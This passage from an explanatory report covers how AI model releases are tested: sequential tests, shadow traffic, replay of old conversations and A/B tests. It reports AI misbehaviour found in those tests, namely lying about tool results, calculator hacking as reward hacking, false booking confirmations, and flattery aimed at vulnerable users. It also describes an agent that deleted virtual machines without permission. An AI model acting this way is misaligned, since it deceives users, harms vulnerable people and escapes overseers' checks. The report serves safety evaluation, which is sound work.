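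One remedy is to divide the 5% among a planned number of checks, for instance 1% for each of five. Sequential tests allow any number of checks. If the groups get equal traffic and have the same fault rate, each fault is equally likely to come from either group. If the new version has doubled the fault rate, two thirds of the faults will come from the new group. In a simple sequential test, the developer keeps a score that starts at 1, multiplies it by 4/3 whenever the new group has a fault, and multiplies it by 2/3 whenever the old group has one. When the new version is no worse, these multipliers average at most 1, which guarantees that the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The developer can check after every conversation and reverse the update if the score reaches 20.

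In the running example, detecting a true doubling of the fault rate takes about 55 faults on average, or 1.8 million conversations per group. If the update is 100 times worse, the test detects it after about 11 faults, all in the new group, which takes about 11,000 conversations. The main advantage of a sequential test in a rollout is that it ends sooner when the fault is worse.

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops a more general test from counts of events such as errors or successful sign-ins. Since a test with no end date can run for a very long time, *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) adds a maximum sample size and a rule for accepting that two versions are close enough. Its test also tracks the whole distribution of a measure such as delay, so engineers can see when only the slowest requests get slower.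 *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) reports that Netflix has used sequential tests for its releases. In the paper's data from a streaming canary, adjusting for other information about the devices shortened the test considerably. All of this evidence comes from software where a program can measure an error or delay exactly, and while a sequential test corrects for checking the data repeatedly, it does not correct for a detector that misjudges an answer.

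### Users and subgroups

The calculations so far treat every conversation as independent, but one person's conversations resemble each other. The same user asks about the same illness in the same language, often with the same stored memories. If each user has *m* conversations, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *r* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how alike one user's conversations are. With ten conversations each and *r* at 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and the required sample rises from 2.35 million to about 4.5 million. If a fault depends entirely on who the user is, *r* is 1, and 300,000 clean conversations from 30,000 people count as only 30,000 independent observations, which rule out a fault that affects more than 1 user in 10,000.

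The usual solution is to analyse the results by the unit that was randomly assigned, which in Netflix's example is the device. A chat service can count the users who encountered at least one fault instead of counting faults.

An overall average can hide a fault that affects only one language, one phone app or one group of vulnerable people. The rule of three applies to each group separately, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use for age and sex groups in drug safety. If 0.5% of an assistant's conversations are in a particular language, a trial of 300,000 conversations with no faults includes just 1,500 in that language, which is enough to rule out only fault rates above 1 in 500 for that group.

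Checking groups separately can also find a fault faster. Suppose the rise from 1 to 2 faults per 100,000 comes entirely from that one language, where the rate has risen to about 201 per 100,000. Detecting this takes about 4,000 conversations in the language per group, which arrive after about 800,000 conversations overall, a third of the 2.35 million needed to detect the rise in the average. But a developer who checks 20 separate groups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% by 20 brings that chance back to about 5% and raises the requirement to about 1.5 million conversations overall, which is still below 2.35 million.

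Language and platform are easy to record, but vulnerability is harder because a developer can only guess from what people write whether they are in a crisis. That guess depends on another imperfect detector, and many people would object to a company making it.

### Shadow traffic

With shadow traffic, both versions answer every copied request, so the comparison needs fewer requests than an A/B test. If the two versions fail on unrelated requests, the running example needs 2.35 million requests, half as many as an A/B test. If the new version fails on every request the old one failed on, plus an equal number of others, about 785,000 would be enough.

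Shadow traffic is seriously limited for testing chatbots because users respond only to the old version's answers. The new version only ever writes the next reply in a conversation the old version shaped, so a tendency to flatter that builds up over twenty turns of back-and-forth may never show. Users also can't rate answers they don't see. Google warns that if both versions share a cache, which stores recent results for reuse, the copied requests make the new version look faster than it would be alone. Copying traffic also takes nearly as much computing as serving it.

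Shadow traffic is most useful where a wrong answer could do serious harm and professionals are already doing the task. For high-risk medical uses, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends first running the model alongside the existing workflow and recording its outputs without acting on them.

The best description of shadow traffic in commercial use comes from Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks*. They work at Cisco, whose product uses trained models to detect attacks on customers' AI systems. Cisco never modifies a released detector. It tests each new version on a prepared set of prompts, runs it in shadow beside the old one, then moves customers over gradually. It usually keeps one version in production and one in shadow. The whole process takes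 days to weeks, and Cisco bases its decisions on changes in false alarms, missed attacks and the share of prompts flagged. Swanda and colleagues don't report how many faults the shadow stage caught, so their account shows that a large company can use the method but not how well it works.

### Written rules for promotion and rollback

Several papers from 2026 propose writing release conditions in a form that software can enforce. Wu and Xu call theirs a kernel contract, where the kernel is the program that runs the model's weights. For each measure, the contract sets a limit, the slices of traffic it applies to, and the action to take if the new version exceeds that limit. The system logs a minor breach, holds the release or sends the affected slice to a safer set-up after a more serious one, and returns to the reference version after the worst.

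The contract applies at four stages: an offline check, shadow traffic, a canary and full promotion. A candidate gets all the traffic only after it stays within the limits for a set time at the largest canary share. The system then keeps checking a sample of requests. It records fingerprints of the weights, the serving software and the contract at each promotion.

Wu and Xu tested only the offline check, on the same small model and 500 questions as in their serving experiment. The shadow, canary and promotion stages are still only a design. Of seven serving set-ups, the contract approved one outright, approved another with a note about slow responses, put three under extra safeguards and rejected two. The contract allowed at most 15% of questions to show a marked shift in the model's next-word probabilities. The three set-ups put under extra safeguards would have passed on all 500 questions,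 with scores between 9.4% and 11.4%, but they scored 27% to 34% on the 62 questions where the model was nearly undecided. This is evidence for checking slices separately.

Sadeghian and colleagues have tested more of a rollout, though not on language models. After a rollback, their system also decides when to retrain. If the new model was worse, the system waits before retraining but can end the wait early in an emergency. If the cause was corrupted data, it waits until the data recover or a long time limit passes. When retraining was expensive, the full method beat three simpler policies on four of the 13 data streams, within a limited range of costs. On the stream chosen to test recovery from corrupted data, the system rolled back as intended but still did worse than policies that just retrained.

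Other proposals are useful mainly as checklists. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a gate for a model with about 4 billion weights. A candidate must improve on its predecessor in a statistical test that counts each family of related questions once, and its accuracy on each earlier release's test set must not fall by more than 5 percentage points. A check that nobody ran counts as a failure, which is a sensible rule for any release. To roll back, the operator points the model's alias (the stable name that users' requests go to) at the release from which the current one was trained. But the gate uses prepared questions, and a 5-point allowance does not protect against a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

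*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends rolling back the whole configuration, including the search indexes and data processing that a model depends on. This is good advice, because nobody may have tested the old model with the new index or prompt. Qi and colleagues recommend automatic rollback for agents when, for example, private data leaks or the pattern of tool calls becomes abnormal. Răduță and colleagues propose a canary of about 10% of traffic with automatic rollback, but their example is an imaginary insurance company with made-up figures.

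### Large services and small deployers

The same arithmetic affects large and small services very differently. A large service with 100 million conversations a day that puts 1% of them in each group gets 1 million conversations per group per day, while a small company with 1,000 a day that puts half in each gets 500.

| Rise in fault rate | Conversations per group | Large service (1 million a day per group) | Small company (500 a day per group) |
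|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 20% | About 40 | Seconds | 2 hours |
| 5% to 10% | About 430 | Under a minute | 1 day |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | About 23,500 | Half an hour | 7 weeks |
| 1 to 2 per 100,000 | About 2.35 million | 2 to 3 days | 13 years |
| The same, with 0.1% false flags | About 160 million | 5 months | Nearly 900 years |

A large service gets enough conversations to detect common faults long before a sensible soak period ends. Rare faults are harder to detect, and for them a better detector matters more than a bigger canary. A large sample of satisfaction ratings makes the measurement more precise, but it doesn't correct the ratings when users rate the wrong behavior highly.

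The small company can't detect rare faults from its own traffic, even with a canary. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) recommends running a canary on 5% to 10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours, but he didn't test this advice. At 1,000 conversations a day, that is 50 to 200 conversations. If none of them shows a fault, the company can rule out only fault rates above 6% with 50 conversations, or above 1.5% with 200.

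A small deployer can make up for some of this by reading every conversation in its canary, which takes one person about a day and removes most of the detector problem. It can also run 50 to 200 prepared cases after every change, as Commey suggests. He tested prompts this way, with 30 cases per task. When he added generic rules to the prompt of a small open model that answered questions from supplied documents, the number of cases it passed fell from 26 to 9. Many of a small deployer's faults come from its own changes to a prompt or a document collection, and these faults are often big enough for a small test to catch. Small deployers depend on the provider to catch rare faults in the model itself.

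## Can replaying old conversations find faults without exposing users?

Replaying old conversations can find some faults without exposing users. A developer can give a candidate model real messages that people sent to its predecessor, and grade the answers before any user sees one. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation, and Williams and colleagues published the main study of it in June 2026. The method resembles shadow traffic, but the conversations are weeks or months old, so the developer can replay them on a model that isn't ready for live servers and replay them again after a fix. In the study, the method predicted the direction of large changes in misbehaviour well, but overall it was no better than assuming nothing would change, and it underestimated one fault by a factor of 21.

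### How deployment simulation works

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4.

1. It takes recent GPT-5.2 conversations, removes account details and identifying information, and picks user messages from them at random.
2. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message, deletes everything after it, and has GPT-5.4 write the next reply. If the chosen message is a user's third question about tax, GPT-5.4 sees all three questions and GPT-5.2's answers to the first two.
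3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The team adds any new kinds to its list and fixes the instructions that a grader, itself a language model, will use to recognise each one. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the team runs the same graders on live GPT-5.4 conversations and compares the results with the forecast.

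Because the sample in step 1 is random, the team can read the count directly as a rate, which it can't do with prompts chosen for their difficulty. Freezing the graders in step 4 stops anyone from adjusting a definition once the results are in. Step 5 makes the method more accountable than an ordinary safety test, because the team can check a forecast of 25 cases per 100,000 replies against live use, whereas a score of 94% on difficult prompts doesn't predict a rate in live use.

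Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. They studied only the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as making up a tool's results. For those nine categories, the grader, GPT-5, also read the model's private reasoning.

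### How good the forecasts were

The team registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then improved the replay software and filed new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. The team therefore made the published forecasts without having seen the live results, though not entirely before release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

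In the best-known result, replay predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes (92%), against seven (54%) for OpenAI's difficult prompts. Only four of the 13 were blind forecasts for GPT-5.4; replay got all four right and the difficult prompts got two. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were on extremism, where the prompts drew no violations from any model, so each comparison was a tie and counted as wrong. Excluding extremism, replay got nine of ten right and the difficult prompts got seven. Replay's success on extremism was also fragile, because the rise it forecast for GPT-5.4, from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 replies, is about one extra case in 200,000.

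A developer can't know before release which rates will change a lot, so a fairer test covers all 20 categories and compares replay with the simplest forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Replay was closer in 11 categories, but its average error was no lower on the scoring rule the team had registered (p = 0.66). It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, but in only three of the nine where the rate changed less. Replay has its own errors, which outweigh its benefits when rates change little.

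The table gives a selection of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
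| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's best result is for lying about tools, where the rate tripled and the forecast was almost exact. The result for emotional reliance is more worrying, because it rose two and a half times when the method forecast a slight fall, and users seldom report this harm.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and live rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and model. This is weaker evidence for replay than it sounds, because some faults are a hundred times more common than others and stay that way from one model to the next. In the paper's figures for GPT-5.4 alone, GPT-5.2's old rates correlate with the live rates almost as well as the replay forecasts do, at about 0.87 and 0.88 respectively.

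Replay estimated rates better than the difficult prompts did in six of the nine categories where both could be used (p = 0.047). But the paper reports that the team corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the outcomes, and the team doesn't treat the result as confirmatory. The original forecasts of March 6, the only ones written entirely before release, weren't significantly better than either alternative.

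### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, the model does arithmetic in its browser and presents it as a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, meaning a habit that earns reward in training but isn't what the developers wanted. It misleads the user about where the answer came from, even if the answer is right. Williams and colleagues found that their audit of replayed conversations would have exposed the fault before GPT-5.1's release. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it covers a single, fairly common fault that the researchers already knew about.

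The forecast for GPT-5.4 was badly wrong. It implied that calculator hacking would fall by about 85% from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate more than tripled. A developer relying on the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

An error like this can come from the prompts, if people ask the new model different things, or from the environment, if the replay software doesn't reproduce the live product. To separate the two, the team ran another replay after release, giving GPT-5.4 its own live conversations, which don't exist before then. This replay uses the prompts that users sent to GPT-5.4, so any gap between the replayed and live rates comes from the environment. The team then compared it with the replay that used GPT-5.2's conversations. Both ran in the same environment, so any difference comes from the prompts.

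The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The team suspects that its replay software sampled replies from the model differently from the live service, and says it has since fixed this. Errors in the replay software are easier to fix than errors in the prompts, because a developer can't know in advance what people will ask. The two kinds of error can also partly cancel out, so some of the accurate forecasts may have been lucky.

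### Later forecasts in system cards

OpenAI now includes replay forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) called the method "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. One suspected cause was the removal of identifying details from conversations to protect privacy, which may have led the grader to report fabricated facts where there were none.

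By July OpenAI had changed its approach. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it compared a replay of GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship, with a replay of GPT-5.5 on the same kind of traffic, so that errors common to both would cancel. It forecast about the same amount of disallowed content on average, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and bad answers on mental health falling from 0.03% to 0.02%. It also forecast about 30% fewer false claims of finished work, and saw no calculator hacking. Given what happened with GPT-5.4, that last result needs confirming in live use. OpenAI counted a change as significant at the 10% level and did not correct for testing many categories, so if it tested about 20, it should expect around two false alarms.

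To measure the environment's error, OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 on replays of its own conversations. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour, and several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be chance. However, the company couldn't fairly check its April forecasts for GPT-5.5 against live rates, because it had changed the replay software too much since making them. This is a serious gap, because without the check in step 5 a forecast is just another test score. Developers could avoid it by keeping each version of the software running until they have checked the forecasts made with it.

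No group outside OpenAI seems to have replicated the method on its own live traffic, although any company with a large chat service could try.

### Replaying agents

Replaying an agent is much harder because its next step depends on files, websites and servers that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools.

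They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had worked with the coding agent Codex. GPT-5.4 had run the original sessions, GPT-5.5 was the candidate, and a copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools' responses. The simulator had the original session, so that it could return the same result for the same command, and a copy of the code from that time. It could also search a database of past tool responses and had read-only access to network services.

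To test realism, the team showed another copy of GPT-5.4 the real and simulated endings of a session and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it. Random guessing would give 50%. But the team had tuned the simulator's instructions against this detector over eight rounds, and two copies of one model may overlook the same flaws. In July, when OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as both candidate and detector, the detector chose the simulated ending 42% of the time.

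A replay's ability to predict misbehaviour matters more than its realism. When the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, the rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in real staff use. In replay, GPT-5.6 Sol took more actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to than GPT-5.5 did, and monitoring of staff use showed increases of similar size. In one real case, Sol couldn't find three virtual machines it had permission to delete, so it picked three others without asking, killed their running processes and may have destroyed unsaved work. The agreement between replay and staff use is the best evidence so far that the method works for agents. The method still involved some exposure, because some of the replayed sessions came from staff already using a nearly final version of Sol.

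### What outside evaluators could do

Outside evaluators don't have ChatGPT's private conversations, but they could replay public ones. WildChat contains about a million conversations, collected in 2023 and 2024 by giving people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them on each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent ChatGPT conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would have a fault less often, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

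Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on the deception categories from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat prompts at about the same rate as in live use. But forecast errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most connected with agents, which include calculator hacking, than in the others. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Across all categories, a WildChat forecast could be off by a factor of ten.

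Public data are more useful for comparing companies, which can't share their users' conversations with each other. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts on 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models, and that both methods may mainly measure general quality.

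Anyone who can pay for access to a model can run this kind of comparison after its release. To run it before release, an evaluator such as a government institute would need early access from the developer. The developer would also need to publish some live rates, since otherwise nobody could tell how far off the forecasts were.

### What replay leaves out

Like shadow traffic, replay can't show how a conversation develops after the new model's reply, for instance whether the user grows more dependent or more angry. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts, but simulated users may react differently from real ones. Replay also can't reveal faults through users' reactions, because it contains no responses to the new model's answers. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*,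 had reasoning models look for unknown misbehaviour in how users responded.

Old conversations also won't include requests for a feature that didn't exist when people wrote them, such as sending email. Even an ordinary improvement may lead people to attempt harder tasks. The successful forecasts all went from one model to a neighbouring model in the same family, and Williams and colleagues say they are no evidence that the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

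The forecasts also don't cover the traffic that the ChatGPT study left out, such as business accounts and conversations with attachments. A company that builds its product on the API, the interface for outside developers, gets no forecast for its own users. It is right to leave out people who haven't let OpenAI use their data, because the method avoids exposing users to the new model by replaying what some of them told the old one.

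Replay can also miss rare faults. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lowest rate these experiments can detect at about one case in 200,000 messages. Finding an unknown kind of fault takes even more data, because an auditor may overlook a single odd reply. For their audit of 700,000 live GPT-5.4 conversations, Williams and colleagues assumed that the auditor would notice any new fault that occurred at least ten times. Allowing for up to ten new kinds of fault, they could be 95% sure of catching only those that occur at least 2.86 times per 100,000 replies, or about 20 times in the sample. The rule of three, which assumes that one case is enough, would give a limit nearly seven times lower. They found no new faults. To find rarer faults, they suggest replaying more of the conversations likely to go wrong and then correcting the rates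 for the skewed sample.

Replay is also limited by the graders' ability to detect deception, which often depends on reading the model's reasoning. A future model might reason less legibly or learn to hide its intent.

### Which live stages it could shorten

Replay could replace much of the shadow traffic, since it makes the same comparison. The developer would still need some shadow traffic to measure speed and errors on the real servers.

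Replay could also shorten the part of a canary or A/B test that counts known kinds of misbehaviour, provided the early live results match the forecast. For calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, the forecast rate would produce no cases or perhaps one in 20,000 live replies, while the true rate would produce about seven. A canary that collects a million replies a day would reveal the difference in half an hour, if the grader works. Without a forecast, engineers could compare the results only with GPT-5.2's rate, which implies about two cases, and they would need more data to be sure that something was wrong. If the live results don't match the forecast, the developer should distrust the other forecasts too and keep the canary running for its full time.

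Replaying old conversations may protect users most before any live stage, when a forecast like the one for lying about tools would let a developer reject or retrain a candidate that no user has tried. OpenAI says it has already used such results in release decisions.

Even with replay, a developer would still need a canary to find crashes and serving bugs, an A/B test to learn whether people prefer the new version, and opt-in alphas and previews to try new features and long conversations. Specialists would still have to attack the model on purpose, because ordinary past conversations contain few determined attackers. OpenAI describes replay as a complement to red teaming and other adversarial tests. Monitoring after release also has to continue, since it is the only way to check replay's forecasts.

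## Why can ratings and A/B tests favour a worse model?

An A/B test can show which of two versions people prefer, but people sometimes prefer the worse one. In April 2025, users in OpenAI's A/B test liked a new version of GPT-4o, but the company began to withdraw it three days after releasing it to everyone. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

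### How GPT-4o became sycophantic

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. The feedback change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

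Changes that pass separate tests can still fail together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal takes 1 point off a flattering answer and each of three changes adds 0.4 points. With any one change, the flattering answer still loses 0.6 points, so training discourages it and a test of that change shows no problem. With all three, it gains 0.2 points, and training starts to produce flattery.

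OpenAI's teams mostly blamed the feedback, concluding that they had given too much weight in training to the exchanges users liked, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The *New York Times* article draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

### What the checks showed

The offline tests generally looked good, though none measured sycophancy. For the A/B test, engineers chose a handful of their many candidate versions that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Staff called the winner HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

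HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for a "vibe check". A member of the team said that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told the newspaper that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy, which the article places before the launch. If they are right, some staff already knew what the fault was, and the company lacked both a test for it and a rule that let their knowledge stop a release.

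OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It sided with the users and released the update, but later said this was the wrong call. Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was putting automated tests and A/B tests ahead of the experts' judgement.

The decision is easier to understand because OpenAI was weighing measurements from users against a few people's unease, which nobody had turned into a measurement. It could have spent a few days measuring the behaviour that worried them. For example, a tester can describe the same quarrel twice, once from each person's side, and see whether the model tells both people that they are right.

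### Why approval is a poor measure of quality

A thumbs-up records how an answer looked to one person when they read it. Most people never click either button, and those who do may not be typical. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways feedback can mislead. People like answers that support their own views. They rate an answer before they see its consequences. They often can't see what the chatbot did, so they may give a thumbs-up for a booking it never made. A few may deliberately reward harmful answers.

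Counting return visits avoids some of this, because it covers everyone in the test without requiring them to click anything. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said that it cares less about time spent than about whether people got what they came for. It also said that it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". But people can also return because they have come to depend on it.

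OpenAI had some evidence of this before the April update. With a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, its researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people with the worst mental and social outcomes, on average, were those who used it the most. A developer therefore can't assume that more use is good for the user, although the finding doesn't prove that heavy use harmed these people, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more.

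Ratings and A/B tests can also favour a worse model when developers use the same signal to train and evaluate it. If training rewards thumbs-up ratings, the new model should get more of them in an A/B test. If the extra approval comes from flattery, the test will count the flattery as an improvement. The test is an independent check only if it measures something that training didn't reward.

An A/B test also compares a version only with the one before it, so a fault can grow over several updates while each step looks small. After HH's release, Sam Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, one of these was GG, the late-March version that OpenAI restored when it withdrew HH. OpenAI chose GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. So HH had beaten a version that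 was already too flattering. A test against a model from a year earlier might have made the change easier to see.

### An example in numbers

Suppose a developer gives a more flattering version to a million users and keeps another million on the old one. In each group, one user in 50 rates an answer, and 2,000 people (0.2%) are vulnerable, perhaps because they are isolated or prone to delusions. The real share of vulnerable users is uncertain. From a sample of conversations after August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT. Mental health professionals have said these estimates may understate the risk.

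| Per million users | Old version | More flattering version |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up among 20,000 ratings | 16,000 (80%) | 16,400 (82%) |
| Ordinary users who return the next day | 499,000 (50%) | 503,990 (50.5%) |
| Vulnerable users who return the next day | 1,000 (50%) | 1,600 (80%) |
| All users who return the next day | 500,000 (50%) | 505,590 (50.6%) |
| Vulnerable users who come to serious harm | 100 | 300 |

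The flattering version gets better ratings and more return visits, and with groups this large neither result is likely to be due to chance. It also harms 200 more people per million, or 20,000 more among 100 million users. Part of its lead in return visits comes from that harm. Vulnerable users are 0.2% of the group, but their growing dependence accounts for 600 of the 5,590 extra visits, about a tenth.

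Even if all 200 of the additional people harmed added a thumbs-down to the ratings in the table, the new version's approval would fall only to 81.2%, still ahead of the old version, so the ratings would not reveal the harm. In practice, some of those people would probably leave a thumbs-up.

### What happens when a model trains on approval

In 2024, Williams and Carroll tested something like the vulnerable group in this example. They repeatedly trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They chose four situations in which they expected trouble: talking to a therapy chatbot, booking a ticket, asking whether to try something harmful, and discussing politics.

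The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training. Acting as a therapist, it encouraged drug use or violence when users wanted encouragement. When the booking tool failed, the model claimed the booking had succeeded, because users gave bad ratings when told about the error. Similar changes appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion weights.

The therapy results are the most worrying for A/B tests. When only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave harmful answers only to them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. A developer who read a random sample of its conversations would find little wrong, and the model scored about the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

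The obvious remedies did not work well. Adding safety examples improved the scores on the safety tests but barely reduced the harmful advice, even when the examples made up three quarters of the training data. The researchers also had another model remove bad conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead.

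The experiments are evidence that training on approval can do this, but we can learn little from them about how often it does. The users were simulated, and the researchers call one of their set-ups unrealistic because users always enjoyed the harmful choice. Companies also train on many other signals, as OpenAI did. But GPT-4o's failure had the same basic cause, and there the approval came from real people.

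### How people rate flattery

Several groups have since tested how people react to sycophantic answers, and their results don't all agree. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how common such answers are. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the site's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. In an example that The Decoder quotes, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer said visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

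Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, over eight rounds. One version of the chatbot treated the person's behaviour as justified, and the other treated it as wrong. Those who used the sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher and were 13% more willing to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Participants described both versions as objective about equally often.

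This comparison probably overstates the appeal of flattery, because some of the difference must come from people disliking a chatbot that condemns them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral chatbot as a fairer control in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than the neutral group. But they were less satisfied with their real-life social contact (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

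That effect is small, the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory, and participants spent no less time with other people. Still, it shows how an ordinary product test can go wrong. Participants' answers straight after a chat favoured the sycophantic version, and the downside appeared only when the researchers asked about something other than the chatbot. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance.

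Other experiments suggest that the appeal of flattery has a limit. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to put accuracy first, one to be mildly sycophantic, one to be strongly sycophantic, and an ordinary one with no added instructions. When a user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. In separate tasks, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 got feedback on their emails from one. Yet participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, though with about 50 people per version in each task, the study could have missed modest differences.

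*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest or how much money to share. Before deciding, some talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to one told to be more sycophantic, and some to none. People found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic too, giving 63% more arguments for a person's first inclination than against it. But on average it still moved people away from that inclination and made them more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed beforehand, 82.3% had expected the opposite effect on people's choices.

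Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each study compared. People seem to dislike an assistant that contradicts them, and to gain little from one that flatters them more than usual. If so, ratings won't push models towards ever more flattery, but they will make existing flattery hard to remove. If a developer tested a more accurate model against a moderately sycophantic one, the more accurate model would probably lose the A/B test.

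GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o. Outside experts judged it safer, but some users complained that it was cold. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o altogether in February 2026, some of its remaining daily users protested. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users, which it estimated at about 100,000 people, still used the model every day.

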